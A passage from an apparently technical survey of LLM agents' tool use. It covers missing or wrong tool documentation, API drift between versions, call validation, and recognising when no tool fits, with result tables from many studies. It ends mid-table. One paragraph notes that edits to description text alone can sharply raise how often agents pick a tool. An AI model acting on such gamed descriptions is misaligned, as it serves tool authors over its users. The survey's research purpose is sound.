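An agent can use only the information in the tool schema and the responses. An endpoint is underdocumented if its schema omits or misstates something the agent needs to choose the endpoint, call it correctly or interpret the response. This can happen in four ways.

The simplest is missing information. The freight company's schema, for example, gives no unit for the weight.

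An ambiguous tool description can lead an agent to fetch more data than it needs. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Yahoo Finance tool whose description tells the agent to use either `period` or "start and end", but doesn't list start and end as parameters or give a date format. In the paper's example, an agent that needs prices from around last March falls back on `period` and fetches several years of data. With another version of the server that has explicit `start_date` and `end_date` parameters, the agent fetches data for only the dates it needs.

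Some API descriptions are wrong from the start, unlike outdated ones, which were correct until the API changed. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a tool that scores how walkable an address is. The description of its `format` parameter, copied from an unrelated film API, offers the choices "movie, series, episode". An agent could spot this mistake, but it would have no reason to doubt a description that gave the wrong unit of weight.

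Generated tools rarely have incomplete or misleading documentation, because the same model usually writes both the schema and the code. These problems are more common in ToolBench's real APIs. Guo and colleagues found schemas in StableToolBench that omitted required parameters, listed unsupported ones or gave the wrong types. They had an agent call the tools and correct the schemas before testing, which made their comparison fairer but the benchmark less like production.

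Tool documentation is also unusually uniform within each training data set. *DOCSCHISEL* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 kinds of information in the documentation of 14 tool data sets. Every data set gives each tool's name and purpose, but only five describe return values and only two state restrictions on when to call a tool. Documentation in the same data set usually includes the same kinds of information for each tool, so an agent trained on one data set gets little practice at noticing when a tool's documentation is missing something.

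### Defects in public MCP servers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, collected 10,831 MCP servers from five public platforms in March 2025. A program extracted the tools' descriptions and code, and GPT-4o mini compared the two and grouped the problems it found. This produced 18 types of defect. The most common, along with some rarer but serious ones, were:

| Problem | Count | Form |
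|---|---|---|
| Tool name also used elsewhere | 7,894 | Ambiguous |
| Confusing account of what the tool does | 3,572 | Ambiguous |
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 | False or outdated |
| No description of the return value | 3,093 | Missing |
| No indication of when to use the tool | 2,972 | Missing |
| Irrelevant detail | 2,904 | Wordy, but not wrong |
| No description of a parameter | 1,285 | Missing |
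| Behaviour the description doesn't mention | 931 | Missing |
| Side effects left out | 773 | Missing |
| Described behaviour that doesn't exist | 572 | False or outdated |

The counts are only a rough guide. The paper variously treats them as numbers of servers, tools and "cases", so they can't be reliably converted into percentages. A repeated name causes trouble only if a host connects to both servers. A single snapshot can't distinguish descriptions that were always false from those that have become outdated. The comparison checks descriptions only against the server's own code, so it misses errors about any outside service the server calls.

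A smaller study by Hasan and colleagues found even more defects. They scored 856 tools on 103 servers for six components of a good description. Of the descriptions, 97.1% had at least one defect, and 56% didn't explain the tool's purpose clearly. These problems appeared on both official servers and those by independent developers.

Wang and colleagues tested whether such defects matter by writing good and poor descriptions for ten types of server without changing the code. GPT-4o mini then chose tools for 1,000 requests. Stating a tool's purpose clearly, with conditions for use, raised its selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9%, completeness from 8.4% to 14.3% and brevity from 9.1% to 10.6%. A clear purpose mattered most for vague requests, while completeness mattered more for detailed ones.

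In a second test, the model chose among five real servers that did the same job, so the choice made little difference to the user. The researchers had rewritten one server's description, and the model picked that server 72% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. The test doesn't show how often the model would have picked it before the rewrite. A high selection rate also doesn't prove that a description is accurate. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) showed that edits to the text alone can sharply increase a tool's use.

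Task success is a better measure, and by that measure the gains were smaller. When Hasan and colleagues had a language model fill in the missing components, success on MCP-Universe's tasks rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points. But agents took 67% more steps, and results got worse in one in six combinations of model and subject area. Leaving out the usage examples did no measurable harm, so a longer description isn't always better.

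### Removing documentation from ToolBench

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, took the opposite approach and removed information. They selected 212 ToolBench tasks whose tools all worked, 551 tools in total, and had GPT-4 write full documentation for them. They then removed the descriptions of the parameters, the descriptions of what each endpoint does, or both. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

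| Model | Full | No parameter descriptions | No endpoint descriptions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.5 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
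| InternLM2.5 7B | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 49.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2 | 57.1 | 61.8 | 58.1 |

Removing all descriptions lowered scores by 4.9 points on average, compared with 3.9 for removing only the parameter descriptions and 1.9 for removing only the endpoint descriptions. Parameter descriptions mattered more than endpoint descriptions for every model except GPT-4o. This makes sense, because an endpoint's name often makes its purpose clear, while a parameter's name rarely reveals its required format. Small differences mean little, though. GPT-4o's loss with all descriptions removed was about five tasks, and two models did slightly better with no descriptions than with only the parameter descriptions missing.

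These losses probably understate the damage that poor documentation can do in production. ToolBench's endpoints mostly look up data, and the models could still see their names, which often reveal what they do. The "full" documentation was also written by GPT-4, so it may have lacked facts that only the provider knew. Finally, the experiment removed true statements without adding false ones.

### Two endpoints with the same description

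Some gaps in API documentation are impossible to fill by reading. For example, two freight companies could have `hold_slot` endpoints with identical schemas that take an integer weight and specify no unit. One company's code might treat the number as kilograms and the other's as hundreds of kilograms. For a 1,200 kg shipment, the correct value would be 1,200 for the first company and 12 for the second.

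Before the first call, the agent's history is the same for both companies, so the probabilities its policy assigns to each action must be the same too. If the agent sends 1,200 with probability *p*, it is right with probability *p* at the first company and at most 1 − *p* at the second. Its average over the two is therefore at most

[*p* + (1 − *p*)] / 2 = 1/2

whatever the value of *p*. A larger model or more training can't improve on this, because nothing in the input distinguishes the companies. (In reality they would have different names, but this helps only if the model already knows something about them.)

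One of the agent's three options is to assume a default. If a fraction *q* of APIs with this schema use kilograms, an agent that always sends 1,200 is right for that fraction of them. Training can teach such defaults only if the training data reflect the conventions of real APIs. If a generator always uses kilograms, the agent will be overconfident in that default.

The agent can also probe by making a call whose response would differ between the two companies. Suppose the customer shipped 1,200 kg last month and the API has an endpoint for past bookings. If the record shows a weight of 12, the unit must be hundreds of kilograms. The agent's history now includes this result, so the agent can treat the two companies differently. Calling `hold_slot` might not reveal the unit, because both companies could return only a code.

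The third is to ask. The customer knows how heavy the shipment is but probably not which unit the API expects, so someone may have to contact the freight company.

The best option depends on the cost of a mistake. If kilograms is the correct unit with probability *q* and a wrong booking costs *L*, the expected cost of assuming kilograms is (1 − *q*)*L*. With *q* = 0.95 and *L* = $400, that is $20, which is probably more than the cost of asking a short question. For a rough price estimate that the customer will check anyway, assuming kilograms may be good enough.

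The same argument applies to false descriptions. If both schemas say "kilograms" and one is wrong, the text doesn't show which. But here nothing is visibly missing to prompt the agent to ask, and it can't practically verify every statement in every schema. It can at least check the statements where an error would have serious consequences.

### What training can teach, and when a probe is unsafe

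Training can teach an agent to notice a gap in the documentation, find a call that would fill it and recognise when to ask instead. To teach this, the training schemas must be incomplete, and the hidden behaviour must vary between episodes that use the same schema. If an unlabelled weight is always in kilograms in the simulator, reinforcement learning rewards the agent for memorising the unit instead of checking it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) tests this kind of learning with underspecified tools that the agent has to work out by observing their behaviour.

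A probe is unsafe if it has effects that the user didn't ask for and can't easily undo. A one-cent test payment still moves money, and a test email still reaches someone. Even a freight hold with the wrong weight may stop other customers from booking until it lapses. Lookups and a provider's test mode, if it has one, are safer.

However, the agent relies on the same documentation to tell which calls are lookups. Schemas can omit side effects as well as units, as they did in 773 cases in the MCP study. When the agent can't tell whether a call changes anything, asking is safer than trying it.

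### Rewriting the descriptions

Developers can also repair API documentation before the agent sees it. Guo and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. To create its training data, they had a language model rewrite the descriptions of 991 ToolBench tools according to general guidelines, such as stating when to use a tool. An agent then tried the tools on 2,189 generated requests, and the researchers used its failures to improve the descriptions further.

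Qwen3-4B learned to produce these improved descriptions. At first, most of its training examples included a summary of the trial calls, but later most contained only the original description and parameters. The model can therefore rewrite a new tool's description without calling the tool.

The researchers tested it on 4,585 ToolBench tools absent from training and on the APIs of Spotify and the film database TMDB. The table gives the percentage of requests that GPT-4.1 completed with each set of descriptions:

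| Test | Original | General guidelines only | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, one step | 59.2 | 61.6 | 60.7 |
| ToolBench, several steps | 33.5 | 41.5 | 44.6 |
| TMDB | 49.5 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Spotify | 34.9 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

The guidelines alone account for much of the gain, except on TMDB. On the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL), where the original scores were mostly higher, the trained rewriter raised the scores of three strong models by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

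Guo and colleagues also found that rewriting tool descriptions helped a small agent, Qwen3-4B, much more with unfamiliar APIs than training it on other tools did. Fine-tuning the agent on the 991 tools raised its average success on TMDB and Spotify only from 54.1% to 55.0%. Rewriting the descriptions instead raised it to 62.1%, and doing both raised it to 62.9%.

But the identical-description argument also applies to the rewriter, which would write the same text for both freight companies. It can safely add that a latitude lies between −90 and 90, because that is always true. For the walkability tool, however, it also added an instruction not to URL-encode the address, although the original description called for an encoded one, and it made no call to check which was right. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriter may invent constraints, but they haven't measured how often. If it invented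 a unit, the description would be wrong instead of incomplete, and the agent would no longer have a reason to ask about it.

DocsChisel, the method Lu and colleagues propose, brings in new information by running the agent on requests with known solutions. A language model examines the failures and decides what to add, remove or reword in each tool's documentation. The method runs five rounds of this by default and keeps the version of the documentation that works best on separate validation requests. If the known solution for a 1,200 kg shipment contains the value 12, the method can discover that the unit is 100 kg.

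In tests with 74 tools, DocsChisel raised task success by 96% on average relative to the original documentation. The tests used new requests for tools it had already seen, so they don't show how it would do on unseen tools. The result also depended on which model rewrote the documentation. On data-analysis tasks, the same GPT-4o agent completed 56% with documentation rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21% with documentation rewritten by GPT-4o.

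DocsChisel takes 12.65 minutes and about 4,500 tokens per tool, so processing the 18,505 tools in TheMCPCompany one after another would take more than five months. Someone would have to supply requests with correct solutions for each tool, and the study had 28 for each. A new agent might also need different documentation, because removing the labels that mark parameters as optional lowered the success of GPT-4o and GLM-5 but raised that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.5 points.

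## API versions and drift after training

An agent deals with three versions of each API: the one in the model's training data, the one the tool schema describes, and the one the service runs. If only the training data is out of date, the agent can still succeed by reading the schema. But if the API changes and the schema no longer matches it, the agent can call the API incorrectly even if it reads the schema carefully.

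### Five kinds of change

Suppose the online shop updates its API after an agent has learned to use it. The update could take any of these forms:

| Change | Example | Does an old call cause an error? | Do the schemas differ? | Can it be silent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed surface | `order_id` becomes `order_number` | Usually | Yes | No |
| Altered schema | `get_order` gains a `postcode` parameter | Only if the parameter is required | Yes | No |
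| Changed meaning | Refunds go to store credit instead of the card | Sometimes | Only if the provider updates the text | Yes |
| Removal | The shop withdraws `get_order` | Yes | A tool disappears | No |
| Changed candidate set | The shop adds `get_order_summary` | No | A new tool appears | No |

A change is silent if it produces neither an error nor a difference in the schema, so only a change in meaning can be silent. But an agent can miss other changes too. If the host last checked the schemas a week ago, the model won't see a new optional parameter or a description rewritten since then.

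Real updates often combine several of these changes. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which draws on the version histories of 515 MCP servers, lists more than a dozen patterns. In one, a server adds a tool and rewrites the descriptions of others at the same time.

### How often APIs change

The best figures on changes to web APIs are several years old. In *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs*, Yasmin, Tian and Yang (2020) examined the machine-readable specifications of 1,368 APIs. For 212 of these, they had multiple versions, 1,068 in total, which gave them 856 updates from one version to the next. Of these updates, 251 (about 29%) contained a breaking change, meaning one that can stop existing programs from working.

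Providers rarely gave notice in the specification. For 87.3% of the breaking updates, the previous version had no operations marked as deprecated (still available but due for removal). So about one in four of all updates broke something without this warning. Some providers may have warned developers by email or on their websites, which the specifications wouldn't show.

An agent is also unlikely to learn about a deprecation from a service's responses. Of the 219 APIs with deprecated elements, only three used special HTTP headers or error codes to alert callers, and only 45% named a replacement for every affected operation.

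An API can change without getting a new version number. All 17 people interviewed for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) raise the version number for breaking changes, but they put other changes, such as new endpoints or extra fields, into the latest version. An agent that always calls version 2 can therefore encounter new behaviour, including changes in meaning that the provider wrongly thought were compatible.

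The largest census of MCP servers, *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), compares 37,160 pairs of successive versions from 8,900 servers. It can't detect changes to tool definitions, which matter most to agents, because the registry it uses records only each server's description, package and network address. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, reports that rechecking mainly the servers that changed in the past misses many outdated descriptions.

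Comparing the tools themselves shows the changes more clearly, though for fewer servers. *SchemaCaps* (2026) covers 228 pairs of successive releases, in which developers added 907 tools, or about four per update. It also examines changes that leave every old call valid but let the agent do more. For example, one mobile-automation server added two parameters for local file paths to each of 37 tools.

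Measuring how often a tool's meaning changes silently requires repeating the same calls over time, because registry records and schema comparisons can't show it. *ProbeID* (2026) does this over 77 days and counts seven tools that drifted. A different response doesn't prove that the API has changed, and the paper excludes three more tools that appeared to change, one because the test machine had changed and not the server.

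### The same call, public or private

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a change of meaning with obvious consequences in the GitHub MCP Server. An agent can create a code repository with this call:

```json
{"name": "create_repository", "arguments": {"name": "project-x"}}
```

The call doesn't specify whether the repository should be private. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept the call, but 1.3.0 makes the repository public by default and 1.4.0 makes it private.

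The upgrade itself is fairly safe, since an agent that expects a public repository gets a private one. It is more dangerous for an agent to follow the new schema while calling the old version. A model that reads the version 1.4.0 schema correctly omits the field when the user wants a private repository, but if the call reaches version 1.3.0, the service makes the user's code public and reports success.

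A call based on the new schema can reach the old version of a service if a company runs both versions during an upgrade. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a program that distributes requests at random. Every new-schema call that reached an old copy produced a request for a public repository. If every copy is equally likely to receive a call, half of the new-schema calls reach an old copy. In another test, they rolled the service back to version 1.3.0 while calls were waiting to go out, and all the waiting calls produced requests for public repositories.

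Even if a server announces a change, the notice may come too late for a call the model has already written. In a test with an invented tool, GPT-5.6 Sol left out the recipient because the schema specified a safe default. While the call awaited permission, the server changed the default and announced that its tools had changed. The host kept the model's original arguments, and all 12 calls held this way went to the new default recipient.

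In the GitHub case, the schema records the new default, but a tool's behavior can also change without a schema change. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 of DBHub, an MCP server for databases, still lets a certain call alter the database, while version 0.22.6 rejects the same call with an error. The relevant part of the schema is identical in both versions. An agent that has learned from the newer version that read-only mode blocks such calls could damage data on the older one.

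Kim and Kang showed that valid calls can change meaning between official releases. They recorded these changes on local test systems without creating any real repositories, and their results don't show how often the changes harm users.

### Stale memory

A model can also fail because it learned an old version of an API in training, even if the service and its documentation agree. Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, using Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. They had 17 models write code for 50 tasks in each of three versions, with three attempts per task. The prompt named the version but included no documentation, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

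These are the percentages of attempts that passed for five of the models:

| Model | Training data ends | v0.43 (April 2023) | v1.3 (November 2024) | v2.0 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2025 | 72.0 | 43.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.3 | 26.7 | 70.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2025 | 58.7 | 51.3 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | October 2024 | 37.3 | 18.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | 35.3 | 4.0 | 12.7 |

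Models with more recent training data did better on version 2.0, but they are also stronger in general. Comparing each model's own scores on the two versions partly controls for this. All three models whose data ended before version 1.3 came out did worse on version 2.0 than on version 0.43. Of the eight comparable models whose data extended to the release of version 2.0 or beyond, seven did at least slightly better on version 2.0 than on version 0.43. This fits the idea that the older models' knowledge was out of date.

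Even models trained well after version 1.3 was released did badly on it, so the low scores must have another explanation. Rasyidi and Faiz suggest that models confuse it with the versions before and after. The scoring may also contribute, since code that runs correctly but triggers a deprecation warning doesn't count as a pass. In a separate run of GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's coding tool, code written for version 1.3 passed 25% of the time on that version but 69% of the time on version 2.0.

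Rasyidi and Faiz then gave the models their failed code, the error message and notes on what had changed between versions. GPT-5.4 repaired all 26 programs that had failed on version 2.0, but only one of the 71 that had failed on version 1.3. The model evidently failed on version 2.0 because it lacked information that it was then given.

### Failing to read a new schema

Training can make a tool-using agent less likely to follow the current schema, even though the agent normally receives that schema and shouldn't need to remember the old one. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on household tasks in a text-based game with 13 tools, then changed the tools without changing the tasks.

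The first new version renamed the tools and parameters, so `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` became `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`. The second also combined the 13 tools into five, each with an `action` parameter, so the same call became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The model's instructions described the current tools in each version.

Kim and colleagues also varied the harness, the code around the model that determines what it sees. The minimal harness gives one line of description per tool. The medium one adds a list of the tools that would work at each step, and the rich one also explains how the tools fit together and what the agent is carrying. These are the percentages of tasks that Qwen2.5-7B completed, where GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps:

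| Training on the original tools | Harness | Original | Renamed | Regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Minimal | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Minimal | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Medium | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
| GiGPO | Minimal | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Medium | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

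With the minimal harness, GRPO raised the model's success rate from 7.4% to 55.6% on the original tools but lowered it from 13.5% to 2.7% on the regrouped ones. Renaming alone did little harm to this model, but it reduced the success rate of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, trained the same way, from 56.0% to 19.7%.

With the minimal harness, 81.2% of the GiGPO model's calls to the regrouped tools were invalid, such as `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which belongs to neither version. With the rich harness, only 4.3% were invalid, but the model still lost 17 points, partly because many of its valid calls made no sense at that moment in the game.

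The rich harness would not work unchanged with most production APIs, because it relies on the game's simulator to list the tools that would work at each step, and real services rarely provide such a list. The experiment also uses small models, though Kim and colleagues saw a similar drop in a simulated web shop, where the success rate with the minimal harness fell from 54.7% to 33.5% after the schema changed.

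Training on one version of a schema probably encourages the model to memorise it, because a memorised call earns the same reward as one the model worked out from the description. Developers could counter this by changing how tools are named and grouped between episodes.

### Catching and repairing outdated calls

Developers can check each call against the current schema and ask the model to correct invalid calls, instead of retraining it. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested such a system, SchemaShield-Lite, under three simulated types of drift: descriptions with outdated examples, renamed parameters, and distractor tools with overlapping descriptions.

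When a call fails the check, the model receives a list of the errors together with the current schema and gets one attempt at a repair. If the model didn't name a tool, it first chooses one from the candidate set. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B on 300 examples from DICE-BENCH, which consists of conversations among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL):

| Result | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
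|---|---|---|
| Correct after drift | 71.7% | 58.0% |
| Correct after a plain retry (separate run) | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Correct after repair | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Failures caused by drift that the repair fixed | 19 of 22 | 33 of 45 |

Repeating the request barely helped, so the gain came from telling the model what was wrong. Some of the gain was unrelated to drift, because the model had failed 10 of the 29 examples that the repair fixed on DICE-BENCH, and 12 of the 45 on BFCL, even with the original tools.

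Distractor tools caused most of the accuracy loss on DICE-BENCH. In separate runs, a distractor lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, outdated examples by 1.3 and renamed parameters by 0.7. All three together lowered it by 5.0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the growth of the tool list more closely than small edits to descriptions.

The comparison isn't quite even, however, because every DICE-BENCH task originally offered only one tool, so adding a distractor made the model choose between tools for the first time. An extra tool might do less harm to an agent that already has 20. The model also sees the new names in the renaming test, so the test doesn't cover the case where a host's schema is outdated.

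To check whether the simulated drift was realistic, Chattopadhyay and colleagues examined 11 changelog entries from Notion and Stripe, dated 2022 to 2026. Six directly matched the simulated changes to descriptions or parameters, and three resembled the simulated changes to the candidate set. The other two were larger restructurings that the study didn't cover. Eleven entries are too few to estimate how common each type is, and changelogs contain only changes the provider noticed and chose to announce.

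### Repairs that pass their tests

A model may also have to repair a whole program after an update, and a test run may not reveal that the repair is wrong. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 73 tasks based on documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. In one, Python's `sum()` function becomes more accurate. Nothing crashes, but the function's results no longer match totals already stored in a ledger.

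Chen and colleagues listed a set of possible repairs for each task and ran them all. On average, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed a check on ordinary inputs. Adding a single unusual input based on the release note reduced this to 6.5%, and the check blocked only 1% of correct repairs. For changes that raise no error, the share of wrong repairs that passed fell from 57.1% to 8.0%.

These percentages describe the wrong repairs on the list and not the repairs a model would typically choose. In a further test, models wrote complete programs themselves. These are the percentages of their wrong programs that ran cleanly on an ordinary input and still passed the check:

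| Model | Ordinary inputs | With one input from the release note |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65.3 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.3 | 48.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna made few mistakes, but they were harder to catch. A stronger model can therefore make fewer errors but need more thorough tests to find them.

A model can write the extra inputs for developers. When GPT-5.6 Luna read the release notes and proposed up to three inputs per task, only 7.0% of the wrong repairs on the original list passed. But if a provider changes an API without documenting it, there is no release note to base the test on.

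### Whether validation makes training for drift unnecessary

Developers might reasonably leave the model as it is and rely on validation if SchemaShield-Lite can repair most outdated calls, and the results offer some support for this. All 45 failures that drift caused on BFCL, and 20 of the 22 on DICE-BENCH, were invalid or incomplete calls that the validator could detect. Stronger models may also need fewer repairs, since drift lowered GPT-4o mini's BFCL score only from 86.5% to 84.0%. In one test with Qwen3.5-9B, the repair added an average of about 3.5 seconds per request.

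But Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the meaning of every tool the same, so their experiment couldn't produce errors caused by a change in meaning, which validation can't catch. The GitHub call is valid under both versions, so it would pass a validator and the service would make the repository public. A call to the wrong tool would also pass if its parameters were filled in correctly. On DICE-BENCH, 22 of the 85 calls that were wrong after drift passed the validator, and the 85 include calls the model already got wrong before drift.

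The validator also needs the current schema. If the host's copy is old, the validator will approve outdated calls and may reject correct ones.

Even when an error is detected, the model has to be able to correct it. Llama 4 Scout often failed to name a tool, and the system recovered only one of its 11 drift-related failures on BFCL. In the household game, the environment returned an error message after every malformed call, yet the GiGPO model trained with the minimal harness kept making malformed calls. The message indicated only that the format was invalid, so a more detailed one might have helped. Still, training on a single schema seems to weaken a model's ability to correct its errors, and training on varied schemas could make validation more effective.

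Training also can't supply the missing information when a call's meaning changes. DBHub's two versions look the same to the agent, like the two freight companies with identical schemas. But training can teach the agent to rely less on defaults. In Kim and Kang's tests, a call that included `private: true` asked for a private repository under both versions.

This habit doesn't always work. An early version of Microsoft's Azure MCP server made new resources reachable from the public internet and had no option to prevent it. The next version added the option and turned public access off by default. An agent that reads the new schema and turns public access off gets no protection if its call reaches the old version, which doesn't use the option. To detect the problem, the agent would have to inspect the resource after creating it, when the resource may already have been exposed.

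As with undocumented units, an agent can learn either habit only if the defaults vary between episodes. The reward also has to depend on the final state, and a checker that compares each call with a reference solution would have to accept the extra argument.

The host can do more than the model because it can keep track of which version the model read about. Kim and Kang's system sends each call to that version, or to a successor approved in advance if analysis of its code shows that the call's effect stays within what the user allowed. They tested it on six waiting calls, three of which would become public under the other version. The system completed the three safe calls and blocked the others. Insisting on the original version blocked all six, and approving the new release as a whole let all six through. However, a person must first review how each tool's code works, and three of the 32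 releases they tried needed further review because the code had changed too much.

Another option is to test a tool with known inputs shortly before using it. The check in *ProbeID* accepted 55 of 59 tools but rejected only three of the seven that had drifted. Like other probes, these tests are safest for lookups, which rules out `create_repository`.

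## Recognising that no available tool fits

An agent can have accurate, up-to-date schemas and still have no tool for what the user wants. Irrelevance detection means recognising that no tool in the candidate set can serve the request, and making no call. It is easy to confuse with four other situations in which the obvious call is also wrong:

| Situation | Hard example | What the agent should do |
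|---|---|---|
| No fitting tool | A customer wants an order held until Friday, but the shop's tools can only cancel it or change its address | Say that it can't hold the order |
| Missing argument | A customer wants to return "the bottle", and there is one in each of two orders | Ask which order |
| No tool needed | A customer asks for the sum of two prices already in the conversation, and a calculator is available | Answer directly |
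| Temporarily broken tool | The order search is down, but a search of the shop's help pages still works | Report the fault or try again later |
| Harmful request | Someone asks for another customer's home address, which `get_customer` would return | Refuse, although the tool fits |

An agent that mistakes an outage for a missing tool tells the customer that the shop can't look up orders, which may be false an hour later. If it mistakes an ambiguous request for an impossible one, the customer misses out on a return that the shop would have accepted.

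A model can handle ordinary calls well and still be bad at recognising when no tool fits. *FunctionChat-Bench* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on Korean dialogues. Solar passed 83.6% of the simple requests that needed a call, but only about 3 of the 23 turns in which the user was making small talk or wanted something no tool offered. It also passed only about 3 of the 36 turns in which it should have asked for a missing detail. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 61.2% of the simple requests and nearly all of the 23 turns with small talk or no suitable tool.

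Models also call tools for problems they can solve alone. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested models on school-level maths problems with and without tools. On problems that six API-based models usually solved unaided, average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% when tools were available. Part of the drop may be a selection effect, if the researchers chose the easy problems using the same runs that served as the baseline. But the models evidently didn't reserve tools for problems that needed them, since they called tools almost as often on easy problems (0.53 times per problem) as on hard ones (0.58).

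### Why generated tasks teach the opposite habit

Most of the collections and environments described so far are designed so that the requests and tools match. ChatGPT wrote ToolBench's requests to fit endpoints that had already been chosen, and GPT-5 wrote Agent World Model's tools to fit the environment's tasks.

ToolBench, APIGen and SynthAPI then drop any task without a working solution, which removes most of the remaining unsolvable requests. Nearly every request left in the data therefore has a tool that fits it.

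A short calculation shows what reinforcement learning does with such data. Suppose that a completed task and a correct refusal each earn 1 and everything else earns 0. Let *p* be the probability that some tool fits the request, and *s* the agent's success rate when one does. Trying then earns *ps* on average and declining earns 1 − *p*, so declining is better when

*p* < 1/(1 + *s*)

Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a solvable task or declining an unsolvable one, and 0 otherwise. If it completes 60% of solvable tasks, it should decline whenever the probability that a task is solvable is below 62.5%. But if every training task is solvable, declining always earns 0. Training then makes the agent less likely to decline, even when the tools seem to fit poorly, and the data contains no unsolvable tasks to correct this.

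Developers have good reason to filter out tasks that are unsolvable by accident, because an agent learns nothing useful from them. If a bug made one of Agent World Model's tasks impossible and the agent correctly reported this, it would get no credit, because the checker tests whether the task was completed. Unsolvable tasks help only if the developer knows which ones they are and rewards the agent for refusing them.

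### Irrelevance on the Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) tests irrelevance detection with items in which none of the available tools can serve the request. EvalScope lists 240 of these items in the original set and 884 in the "live" set, which comes from users' contributions. A model passes if it replies in text without making a call, even if it falsely claims to have done the task. Another 16 items test relevance, where a suitable tool exists and the model should call it.

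Zeng and colleagues report that leading models averaged 80.2% on irrelevance, so they made an unwanted call in about one case in five. Open models averaged 62.5%. The paper names its leading models as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6. Claude Haiku is Anthropic's small model, and all five are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the average may understate what the best current models can do.

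Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, report scores for individual models, which they ran with one common set of prompts and tool formats:

| Model | Relevance | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.5% | 62.7% |

There are only 16 relevance items, each worth 6.25 points, so GPT-5 mini passed seven and Gemini 3 Flash passed twelve. Irrelevance scores use far more items but depend heavily on the setup. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 93.7% in the benchmark's own setup and 77.7% in the common setup. A difference of a few points between models in different papers therefore means little.

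### The turn that BFCL doesn't score

BFCL also removes tools mid-conversation. Its multi-turn part has 800 items in four categories of 200. In the missing-function category, a tool needed for the user's request is absent for one turn and appears on the next. In the missing-parameter category, the user leaves out a necessary value and supplies it one turn later. Under the benchmark's task definition, the model should ask for what is missing and make no call.

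However, Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips this turn because the reference solution contains no calls to compare against. A model therefore scores the same on that turn whether it guesses or asks, although a guess may change the stored data and cause a failure later. A model that asks again on the next turn without making a call fails the item. BFCL's developers once included a check but removed it eight days later.

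A rise in the missing-function score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to notice a missing tool. For example, the gain that Abdelaziz and colleagues reported for Granite-4.1-8B in this category could come entirely from the turns on which all the tools were present.

Liu and Han recovered the intended test by pairing each altered item with the original. In a missing-function pair, the user's words are the same and only the candidate set differs. They kept 223 pairs in which the complete request calls for a change to the stored data, such as placing an order. A model does well if it attempts a change when nothing is missing and holds back when something is. The decision score is the average of these two rates, so a model that always acts and a model that always asks both get 50%:

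| Model | Acts when nothing is missing | Holds back when something is | Decision score | Official score on the altered items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
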